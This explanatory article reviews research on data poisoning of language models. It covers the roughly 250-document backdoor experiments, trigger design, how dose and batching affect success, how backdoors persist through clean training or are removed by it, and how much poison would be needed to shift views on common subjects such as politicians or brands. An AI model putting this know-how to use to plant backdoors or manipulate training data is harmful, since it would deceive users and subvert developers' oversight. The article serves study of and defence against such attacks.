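# Can a small number of poisoned documents change how a language model treats common subjects?

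## What is data poisoning, and what would it mean to poison a common subject?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training text to change what the trained model does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The idea is older than chatbots, and NIST's list of real cases includes people who sent millions of emails to try to confuse Gmail's spam filter. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, have the same weakness on a larger scale, because their developers gather much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

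Experiments since 2025 have shown that about 250 documents can teach a model to react to a rare string of characters, even when the rest of the training set is many times larger. Many people would worry more about poisoning that changed what a model says about Boeing, a vaccine or a sitting president. The web already holds an enormous amount of text on those subjects, so it is not obvious that 250 more documents would make any difference.

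### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters per token, or roughly 75 words per 100 tokens.

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody labels the text as true or false, so training on a sentence that praises Airbus or Boeing makes similar sentences slightly more probable in the same way, whether the sentence is honest or planted.

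Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) and produces a "base model", which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted 7.4 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo 3, a family of models whose data anyone can inspect. That is too much text for people to check, so developers rely on software to filter out bad pages and remove duplicates.

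Post-training covers all the later stages, which turn the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that acts through software tools. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers and then reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. These stages use far less data, of much higher quality. Fine-tuning is a narrower term for training an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. Post-training usually includes some fine-tuning, but a hospital that trains a finished model on its own radiology records is also fine-tuning it.

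An attacker can poison the data at any of these stages. If they can alter only the pretraining data, the effect must survive the clean post-training that follows, so many studies report separate results for the base model and the finished assistant.

### What an attacker might want

The classic aim of data poisoning is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A rare trigger is a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so users and testers who never type it see a normal model. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal operation for the attack to escape suspicion. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to plant three such backdoors, one to make the model produce gibberish, one to make it repeat its private instructions and one to make it comply with harmful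 requests.

A backdoor's trigger can also be ordinary words, names or topics that occur naturally in users' requests. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths of a kind that could appear on one chosen company's machines, so the victims would supply the trigger themselves in the course of their work. Such a trigger is still rare across all users, so it meets NIST's condition, but it is routine for the people the attacker is targeting. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish fixed strings from triggers that are concepts, such as a writing style or a reference to an ethnic group.

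Untriggered poisoning is meant to change a model's answers on a subject for every user who asks, without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues call their version "belief manipulation", and they used it to make models favour one brand of printer over another, or get a fact wrong, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

It is not always clear whether an attack uses an ordinary trigger or no trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack on fine-tuning data that makes a model answer as if it had been told to describe Joe Biden negatively. One could call Biden's name the trigger or say that the attacker has poisoned the subject of Biden. It is more useful to distinguish attacks by what the model has to learn. For a backdoor, it must learn to behave one way when the trigger is present and another when it is absent, whereas untriggered poisoning has to replace what the model would otherwise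 have said about the subject.

### Three ways to measure the amount of poison

Let *n* be the number of poisoned documents, *N* the number of documents in the whole training set, and *m* the number of clean documents on the same subject as the poison. Three measures follow:

- The poison count is *n*.
- The poison rate is *n*/*N*.
- The on-topic share is *n*/(*n* + *m*).

One can do the same sums in tokens, and many studies do.

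These measures can give very different impressions of the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model tested and 0.00016% for the largest. The same 420,000 tokens would be about one token in 18 million in a corpus of 7.4 trillion.

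This rate is close to zero, but the on-topic share depends on the subject. If the 250 documents concern a newly invented string, they are everything the corpus holds about it, so the on-topic share is 100%. If they concern a famous politician whom 100,000 clean documents already discuss (a made-up figure, and probably a low one), the share is about 0.25%.

Now let the training set become ten times larger, with the same mix of subjects, while the attacker adds nothing:

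| Measure | Corpus of 260 billion tokens | Corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | 250 documents | 250 documents |
| Poison rate | 0.00016% | 0.000016% |
| On-topic share, invented string | 100% | 100% |
| On-topic share, politician | 0.25% | 0.025% |

For the invented string, only the rate falls in the larger corpus, while the count and the on-topic share stay the same. If the attack works equally well in both corpora, the rate evidently does not matter much, but this result does not show whether the count or the on-topic share matters. Separating the two requires a subject on which the amount of clean text also grows.

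"Common" is also a matter of degree. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million appearances of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the corpus behind the earlier OLMo-2 models. Luxembourg is hardly obscure, yet the same amount of poison would make up about 65 times as large a share of the text about Luxembourg as of the text about China. Mozafari and colleagues found a similarly uneven spread for people, organisations, works of art and products.

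### Common subjects and rare claims

On-topic share depends on how broadly the subject is defined. The web has plenty of text about Boeing and Airbus, but presumably much less about which of them gives airlines better after-sales support, one of the comparisons that Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) wrote for their experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. So 250 poisoned documents would be a negligible share of all the text about Boeing, but they might be the majority of the text on that particular comparison.

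So a subject can be common while a given claim about it is rare. Chan and colleagues separately count how often a country appears and how often two countries appear together, and they regard "which is larger, France or Brazil?" as something a model has to learn in its own right. Their small models, with 163 million parameters (adjustable weights), did not learn to make such comparisons from natural text alone, although that text mentions countries constantly. At least at that size, a model can be trained on plenty of text about two things without learning how they compare.

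Other claims already appear often in training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sorts training documents by their stance on policy issues. Among the documents it classified from one version of the open corpus Dolma, 1,427 supported an expanded welfare state and 438 opposed it, while 1,310 supported law-and-order policies and 1,774 opposed them. Anyone who planted text on either issue would be adding to many existing documents on both sides.

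If an experiment shows that a small amount of text changes a model's preference between two famous carmakers, the attacker may have overcome a lot of opposing evidence, or may have filled a gap where there was little evidence. Overcoming opposing evidence would be much more alarming for elections or medicine.

If a corpus grows, and the clean text on a common subject (*m*) grows with it, must the poison on that subject grow too? Let *n*\* be the smallest number of poisoned documents that produces a given effect. If *n*\* stays constant as *m* rises, the count is what matters, and changing how a model treats a famous politician takes no more poisoned documents in a huge corpus than in a small one. If *n*\* rises in proportion to *m*, the poisoned share of the text on that subject is what matters, and a corpus ten times as large requires ten times the poison. *n*\* could also rise more slowly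 than *m*. If it rose with the square root of *m*, a hundredfold increase in clean text would require only ten times the poison.

However, developers tend to enlarge the model along with the corpus, often at around 20 tokens of text per parameter. Larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this could offset some of the dilution. A fair test of *m* would therefore vary the amount of clean text on the subject while keeping model size fixed.

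### What counts as success

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. A careful study also tests prompts without the trigger, because a model that always showed the behaviour would have a perfect attack success rate even though the trigger made no difference. Souly and colleagues trained one backdoor that switched the model from English to German. They recorded how often the model stayed in English when the trigger was absent and when the prompt contained a similar but different string.

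Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the planted behaviour appeared at least once. On this measure, their largest model reached 92.7% with the ordinary trigger. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.92<sup>32</sup> is about 0.93. The measure makes sense when an agent will meet the trigger many times and one success does the damage, but it doesn't mean that the model misbehaves on nine out of ten attempts.

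When poisoning has no trigger to test, researchers compare the poisoned model with a clean one. To measure preferences, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of opposing sentences, for example that HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson and the reverse, and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. Graf and colleagues used a similar test to score how often a model favors the attacker's choice, from 0% (never) to 100% (always). Their clean base models scored between 52% and 55%. Poisoning raised the scores by 3 to 21 points, depending on the amount of poison and the size of the model.

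For facts, the natural measure is whether the model's answer changes. *Layer of Truth* (2025) gives models further pretraining on poisoned text and tracks how often they prefer the wrong answer as training proceeds. The changes came in abrupt steps, so an average over many facts can hide that some answers have flipped completely while others have not changed. The form of the question also matters. In one example, a model that had correctly answered "puck" switched to "ball" when asked directly or in true-or-false form, but the example doesn't show how it would answer in other formats.

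A 10-point shift in preference and a backdoor that works 90% of the time are different kinds of result. The backdoor's success rate starts at about zero, because a clean model almost never does what the attacker wants. The preference score starts near 50%, and a 10-point rise is equivalent to two comparisons in twenty changing sides. A comparison can change sides when one sentence becomes very slightly more probable than its mirror image, even if the assistant would never write either. However, the small shift could affect everyone who asks about the subject, while a rare trigger affects only the people who encounter it.

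A backdoor's success rate and a shift in preference are different measures, so their sizes can't be compared directly. If 250 documents produce a backdoor that works 90% of the time, and the same amount of text moves a preference by 3 points, it doesn't follow that the common subject is thirty times harder to poison. It is more informative to keep one measure and find how much more poisoned text it takes to produce the same shift when there is more clean text on the subject.

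## What did the experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents find?

Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker could poison 0.1%, which is a billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus. They trained all their models, from about 600 million parameters to 7 billion, on the same 100 billion tokens. When the corpus size is fixed, the poison rate and the poison count rise and fall together, so their results couldn't show whether an attacker needs a certain rate or a certain count. For example, their gibberish backdoor survived post-training at a poison rate of 0.001%, which in that corpus is about a million tokens.

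In October 2025 Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus by changing the size of the corpus while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre for data science and AI).

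### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the most from a given amount of computing power, so the smallest was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which brought the total to 24 combinations. Because training results vary by chance, they ran each combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

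The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a rare trigger. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then randomly chosen tokens. Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish because they can measure it directly in a base model, while other backdoors, such as one that inserts flaws into computer code, can be reliably measured only after further training.

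To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. For a text of *T* tokens, where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of token number *t* given the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p<sub>t</sub>* ).

If every token had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The team took 300 clean excerpts, had the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. A model that always wrote nonsense would score close to zero, because the trigger would make no difference. An increase of more than 50 means the text is clearly degraded.

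With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and with 500 it succeeded earlier in training. These are the approximate results for 250 documents, as they appear in the curves that Anthropic published:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate | Point in training where perplexity starts to rise | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
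| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor later and more weakly than the others, although it had the highest poison rate. If the rate had determined the outcome, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. With 500 documents, the difference between the models disappeared. All four curves rose together between about 25% and 55% of the way through training and ended between about 355 and 460.

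The well-known figure of 250 poisoned documents is only an approximate threshold, because the team tested nothing between 100 and 250. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after roughly 100 to 150 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have ended just before the backdoor took hold. In the 600-million-parameter model, it began to climb later, after around 150 to 250. The order of magnitude stayed nearly constant, but the exact number presumably depends on the trigger, the behaviour and the training settings.

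### Was it just that larger models learn faster?

The larger models in the table were also trained on more text, so they may have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by needing fewer examples. The near-constant number of poisoned documents would then be a coincidence, and it might not hold if a developer trained a model of the same size on far more text.

The runs with half and double the usual data isolate the effect of dilution, since they change the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in all three corpora. The 2-billion-parameter model gave the same result, though its curves were noisier and reached different heights. Dilution therefore did little to weaken the attack, at least over a fourfold range.

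In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. They resumed pretraining the version with 6.9 billion parameters, adding poisoned text to install the backdoor that switches the model from English to German. Each poisoned example was an ordinary passage with the trigger inserted at a random point and the next 300 tokens translated into German.

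Switching languages is harder to learn than producing gibberish, because the model must go on writing sensible text. It is also easier to test before post-training than harmful output is. A base model with no safety training will often continue a harmful text anyway, so a backdoor that made it do so couldn't be detected until after post-training. German in the middle of an English passage is easy to spot at any stage, and a more capable model doesn't automatically score higher.

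In one experiment the team took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches in its original training. (A batch is the group of examples that the model processes before each adjustment of its weights.) The latest copy had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the earliest. The team then trained each copy on batches containing only poisoned examples. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, for every copy. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches. When each copy instead used the learning rate from its point in the original training, the number of batches needed was roughly the same, although the earliest copy gave noisier results.

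### Why the same poison works better when it is spread out

The backdoor took four batches to learn. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 examples, so that is about 4,000 poisoned examples, around sixteen times the well-known figure of 250. The two experiments used different models and tested different behaviours, so the exact ratio isn't very informative. Another experiment in the same series suggests that how the poisoned examples were packed into batches explains some of the difference.

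Here the team mixed poisoned and clean examples and separately varied how often poisoned batches appeared and what fraction of each poisoned batch was poisoned. When they held the fraction constant, the model needed the same number of poisoned examples whether poisoned batches were frequent or rare, so the clean batches in between made no visible difference. When they raised the fraction, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate.

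Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but also on how many sequential gradient steps include any of them. A gradient step is one adjustment of the model's weights, based on the average of the adjustments computed for each example in a batch. If 100 poisoned examples are spread across 100 batches, the model takes 100 steps that are each partly based on poisoned data, and each step starts from where the last one ended. If all 100 are in a single batch, the model takes only one such step. The poisoned examples influence that step more strongly, but it has less effect than 100 successive steps.

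The hypothesis fits the results, but the team did not test it in isolation. It also affects how to interpret the 250-document result. If the 13-billion model had been trained with batches as large as Pythia's, about two million tokens each, 250 randomly placed documents would almost all have landed in different batches, because there would have been some 124,000 of them. The same would be broadly true of the smallest model, with its 5,700 batches. The number of documents would then nearly equal the number of poisoned steps, and the runs from scratch couldn't separate their effects. An attacker who can't choose where documents land still gets this favourable spacing.

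The team also used the Pythia runs to check how selective the backdoor was. Prompts without the trigger still got English. Prompts with a similar but different string sometimes got German at first, which somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy, the share of such prompts that the model handles normally. Continued training on clean text soon restored that accuracy. It also lowered the attack success rate, but slowly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so going from 100 clean batches to 1,000 lowers the rate about as much as going from 10 to 100.

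The follow-up lasted only about 1,000 batches, less than 1% of a full Pythia run, so it doesn't show how much of a backdoor would remain if the poisoned documents appeared only early in training. The experiments with the 72 models didn't test this either, because their poisoned documents were placed at random and some appeared near the end of training.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

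Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so the team could test a far wider range of clean data on a model of fixed size. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's paid service. They now wanted a backdoor with more serious consequences, one that would make the assistant comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present but refuse them as usual otherwise. The training sets combined harmless examples, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and the trigger with a compliant answer.

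Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on either model. Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed more of them than Llama did, and the team couldn't establish why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

The clearest figures come from a further test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to answer in German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Cost limited the team to one or two runs per setting on the largest dataset, but if the number of poisoned examples needed had grown nearly in proportion to dataset size, it would have been hard to miss.

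"Near-constant" is not quite the same as constant, and the team tried to work out the difference. They had a program search for simple formulas that fit the results. For Llama it found

attack success rate = 0.86 × *s*<sup>−0.86<sup>*b*</sup></sup>,

where *s* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples. As *b* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 86%. Solving for *b* shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate rises with log log *s*, the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extraordinarily slowly. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. For the Pythia pretraining runs, the formula did not include dataset size at all.

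These formulas only describe the experimental results, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different results, or a different choice of permitted mathematical operations, could have produced different formulas. It would be unwise to use them to predict what happens with a trillion tokens. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, by Seddik and Seddik (2026), studies the problem in theory, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. If the poison rate falls a hundredfold, a network with fixed internal features needs a trigger ten times as strong, but one that learns its own features needs a trigger only about three times as strong. A lower poison rate therefore still makes the attack harder in their model, but much less so than one might expect.

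Other training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,000 examples and reduced the learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold had no effect that large. The number needed in one training set-up therefore may not hold in another, even for the same backdoor.

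### Clean data that comes afterwards

The order of the data mattered as well. When the team put all the poison at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with harmless examples, the attack success rate fell to almost zero after about 100,000 of them. When the team spread the poison evenly through training, the same amount of clean data did little to prevent the attack. Clean examples between the poisoned ones apparently don't stop a model from learning the backdoor, but enough of them after the last poisoned one can largely remove it.

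Training aimed at the planted behaviour works much faster. The team imitated safety training on a small scale by training the language-switching models on German questions with English answers, which did not require knowing the trigger. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

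The comparison with real post-training is imperfect in both directions. A developer who doesn't know that somebody has planted a German backdoor would have no reason to train against it. But every major developer trains its models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counteracts a backdoor that makes a model comply with them. This agrees with an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, in which a gibberish backdoor survived post-training but a backdoor for harmful requests did not, even at a poison rate of 0.1%.

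The 72 models in the main experiment had no post-training, so the finding that 250 documents are enough is about base models, which most people never use. The experiment did not test whether 250 documents would corrupt a finished chatbot.

### How far the result reaches

The UK AI Security Institute's public summary, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, reports that as few as 250 documents could poison every model tested, and concludes that such attacks may be more feasible than people had believed. Anthropic's summary reports the same finding but limits it to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", a qualification that should be included when citing the 250 figure.

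Both Anthropic and the paper leave open whether harder behaviours need more poisoned documents. Gibberish is about the easiest thing a model could learn, since any improbable output counts as success. Writing subtly insecure code only when a trigger is present is much harder, and it would be surprising if it took the same number of examples. Later work suggests that the number can be much higher. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor for an AI agent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered rather than their share of the training data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. Hu and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, and their agent backdoor never worked after clean post-training.

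Experiments in both pretraining and fine-tuning, across several model families and more than one behaviour, support the claim that the number of poisoned documents required hardly changes as clean data grows. The evidence that this number is about 250 is narrower, covering one kind of gibberish backdoor in one set of base models.

Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues in larger models. The largest of the 72 models had 13 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter. The results show no sign of a reversal, since the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models behaved almost identically, but the leading developers train on far more text than the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model.

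For common subjects, though, the most important limit is that every experiment used a rare trigger, which more computing power wouldn't change. When the team increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's training data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, it added tens of thousands of ordinary questions with English answers. These taught the model to answer in English, but none of them showed the trigger followed by an English answer. The attacker cared only about what the model did after the trigger, and no ordinary example in either dataset contradicted the poisoned ones about that.

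The experiments justify measuring poison by the number of documents instead of their percentage of the training data when the threat is a backdoor with a rare trigger. Souly and colleagues did not poison any subject that the clean data already discussed, so they did not test whether the number needed stays constant when clean documents contradict the poisoned ones.

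## Why might a rare string be easier to poison than a common subject?

A larger corpus contains more clean text about a common subject, which can counteract the poison, but hardly any more text containing a rare trigger. A simple counting model shows roughly how much this could matter.

### A model that only counts

Imagine a predictor that treats some context, such as a question about a politician, as a single case, and learns only how often each continuation follows it. The training data contain *k* poisoned examples with the planted continuation and *m* clean examples with a different one. If the predictor gives the planted continuation a probability of *p*, its total loss (the error that training tries to reduce) in that context is

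loss = −*k* log *p* − *m* log(1 − *p*).

The loss is lowest when *p* = *k*/(*k* + *m*), so the best predictor matches the frequencies. This is the on-topic share, calculated for one context instead of a whole subject. Language models train on the same kind of loss, so with enough capacity and training they should tend towards the same value wherever they treat the examples as one context.

Few or no clean documents contain a rare trigger, so *m* is near zero and the poisoned share, *p*, stays near 1 however much unrelated text the corpus contains. Even if two clean documents contained the string, and a corpus 20 times larger raised that to 40, 250 poisoned documents would still make up 86% of the documents containing it.

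Now suppose the clean data hold 500,000 documents on a subject, and the corpus again grows 20 times with the same mix of text:

| | 500,000 clean documents | 10 million clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Share held by 250 poisoned documents | 0.05% | 0.0025% |
| Poisoned documents for a 10% share | 55,600 | 1.11 million |
| Poisoned documents for a 50% share | 500,000 | 10 million |

At a 10% share, the predictor would give the planted answer one time in ten. The poison needed for a share *p* is *mp*/(1 − *p*), which rises in proportion to *m*.

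This model is crude because it treats every clean document as contradicting the poison, when most documents about a politician probably don't mention the planted claim. It also leaves out the repetition that learning requires. By this model, one example of a new string would be enough, but 100 documents failed in the pretraining experiments, and the smaller doses that Pallakonda and colleagues tested failed even when poison made up almost half of the dataset. An attacker who targets a common subject may therefore have to reach a minimum dose as well as outweigh the competing text.

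Clean examples can sometimes help a backdoor form. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small poisoned dataset could fail to produce a backdoor by itself, yet produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone left it unclear whether the behaviour went with the trigger or with something else they had in common, and the clean examples showed that it went with the trigger. In the counting model, those clean examples belong to a different context (the same task without the trigger), so they add nothing to *m*. Poisoning without a trigger has no separate context for clean examples, so clean answers about a politician compete with it directly.

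### Backdoors in unused space

Theorists argued for a constant poison count well before the experiments on large language models. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) consider classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. An attacker puts a small mark on some spam emails, labels them as ordinary and adds them to the training data. The attack succeeds if the classifier still sorts real email correctly but lets marked spam through.

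Whether this is possible depends on what they call memorization capacity. It is the number of separate sets of inputs on which the learner could give any combination of answers while still agreeing with the correct classifier on real data with probability 1. If the capacity is at least one for the marks available to the attacker, a backdoor exists, and if it is zero, no backdoor can meet their conditions. Where a backdoor exists, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

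(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the failure rate the attacker will accept on marked inputs, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose a linear classifier takes 1,000 input features, but real emails vary in only 900 dimensions. Its memorization capacity is then at least 100, and a mark in the unused dimensions can serve as a trigger. Manoj and Blum also give an example where the capacity is zero, a family of linear classifiers on data that fill a convex region without gaps, leaving no unused space for a trigger.

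In the proof, a learner can be free to give either answer on a set of inputs and still agree with the truth on real data "with probability 1" only if real data almost never fall in that set. A string that nobody uses nearly meets this condition, so the proof supports a constant number of poisoned documents for rare strings. It doesn't cover common subjects such as vaccines, because people do ask about them.

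This kind of bound doesn't explain the figure of 250 either, because the required number of poisoned samples grows with the flexibility of the learner. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that the constant in such bounds can be very large if the attacker wants few errors, but proves that a single poisoned sample is enough in some simple models, so the constant can vary widely.

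In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) replace the all-or-nothing condition with the density of the clean data. A trigger moves an input to a new position, and the attack works better if there are few clean inputs near that position. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, the required shift grows with the square root of the logarithm of the dataset size. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a shift of any size in that direction works. The researchers also prove a similar result for generative models.

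The paper tests the idea on an image generator for handwritten digits by adding a class label, "10", that no clean image had. The generator learned to draw altered sevens for that label and still drew the ordinary digits correctly. This is fairly close to teaching a language model a new string. However, the theorems assume that the poison rate stays fixed, or at least doesn't shrink to zero. If the number of poisoned documents stays constant while the corpus keeps growing, the rate does shrink to zero, and the paper leaves that case open.

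### What dilution costs in theory

Seddik and Seddik do study falling poison rates. In their model, a trigger of strength α moves an input a distance α in some direction, and π is the poisoned fraction of one class. When the poison rate is low, the strength needed for a given attack success rate is

- α = (1/*T*) × (*c*<sub>1</sub>/π)<sup>1/2</sup> if the network's internal features are fixed
- α = (1/*T*) × (*c*<sub>2</sub>/π)<sup>1/4</sup> if it learns its own features

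where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> depend on the target success rate and on how well separated the classes are. If the poison count stays fixed while the dataset grows 20 times, π falls by a factor of 20. The trigger must then be about 4.5 times stronger with fixed features, or 2.1 times stronger with learned ones. The benefit of feature learning can be large. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of a class poisoned, the attack worked 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

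*T* equals √(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*), where *v* is the direction of the trigger and Σ describes how much clean data vary in each direction. If the trigger lies along one of the main axes of variation, with standard deviation *s*, then *T* = 1/*s* and the required strength is proportional to *s*, so a trigger needs less strength where clean data vary less. The paper's commentary states the reverse, that triggers need less strength in directions with large variance, but this doesn't follow from its formula.

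*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with the formula. It proves that, for a class of linear models, the most effective trigger lies in the direction where clean data vary least, because those data give the classifier little information there to counteract the trigger. The same pattern appeared in ResNet-18, a standard image network. If the trigger that users later encounter has a fixed strength, making the training trigger stronger increases attack success only up to a point. Success then declines because examples with a very strong trigger become so easy to classify that they hardly change the weights.

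Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count in language models, but it only partly explains that count. An attacker whose trigger is a particular string may be unable to make it 2.1 times stronger. If the trigger's strength α stays fixed, both formulas require the same poisoned fraction π, so a dataset 20 times larger needs 20 times as much poison.

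This happens because their model assumes that clean data vary at least slightly in every direction. As *s* approaches zero, *T* grows without limit, and the required strength falls towards zero at any given poison rate. This limit corresponds to the unused space in Manoj and Blum's theorem. Feature learning makes dilution less of an obstacle to the attacker, but in these models the obstacle disappears only where there is practically no clean data.

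Unlike poison tied to a rare string, poison that isn't aimed at any particular input competes with all clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to π<sup>*a*</sup>, where π is the poison rate. Their theory gives *a* = 2 for smooth, well-behaved cases, in which a poison rate 20 times lower would do 400 times less damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The study compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so it didn't directly test a fixed number of poisoned documents in a growing corpus, but nothing in the theory suggests that a fixed number would keep its effect.

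### How much poison can the best defence tolerate?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean samples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned samples in a training set of *N*. They reason that once *N*/*n* samples are poisoned, a random draw of *n* samples will on average contain one of them, so the learner can't count on getting *n* clean samples.

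They prove the conjecture only for some simple tasks. In one, the learner must memorise answers to unrelated questions that are all equally common. With 1,000 questions, it needs on the order of 1,000 samples to be likely to have seen any given question, so it can tolerate about *N*/1,000 poisoned samples, which is also how often each question appears in the training set. The attacker must therefore match the number of clean examples of the targeted question, up to a constant factor, as in the counting model, and a training set 20 times larger requires 20 times as much poison.

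In another proved case, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find the right label for each group. The attacker's examples must compete with the clean examples of the whole group. The number of poisoned documents needed to change how a model treats a famous politician therefore depends heavily on whether the model handles all text about that person as one group or as thousands of separate questions.

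The conjecture describes the best possible defence, and ordinary training may fail with much less poison. The attacker in the conjecture can also delete clean samples, which someone who only publishes web pages can't do.

### One large subject or thousands of small ones?

Counting all 500,000 documents as competition assumes that a model pools all its training text on a subject. Suppose instead that the model learns each question about the politician separately, and that the documents divide evenly among 5,000 questions, with 100 on each. An attacker who adds 250 documents on one question then supplies 71% of the documents on it. If models learn this way, some thinly covered questions about a common subject may be almost as exposed as a rare string.

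That lets an attacker poison one question with few documents, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to poison the whole subject. A 10% share of all 5,000 questions still takes 55,600 documents. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) raises a related objection to the Lethal Dose Conjecture. The conjecture applies to one input at a time, and the poison that changes one answer may not change another, so it can overestimate the power of attacks that must change many answers at once.

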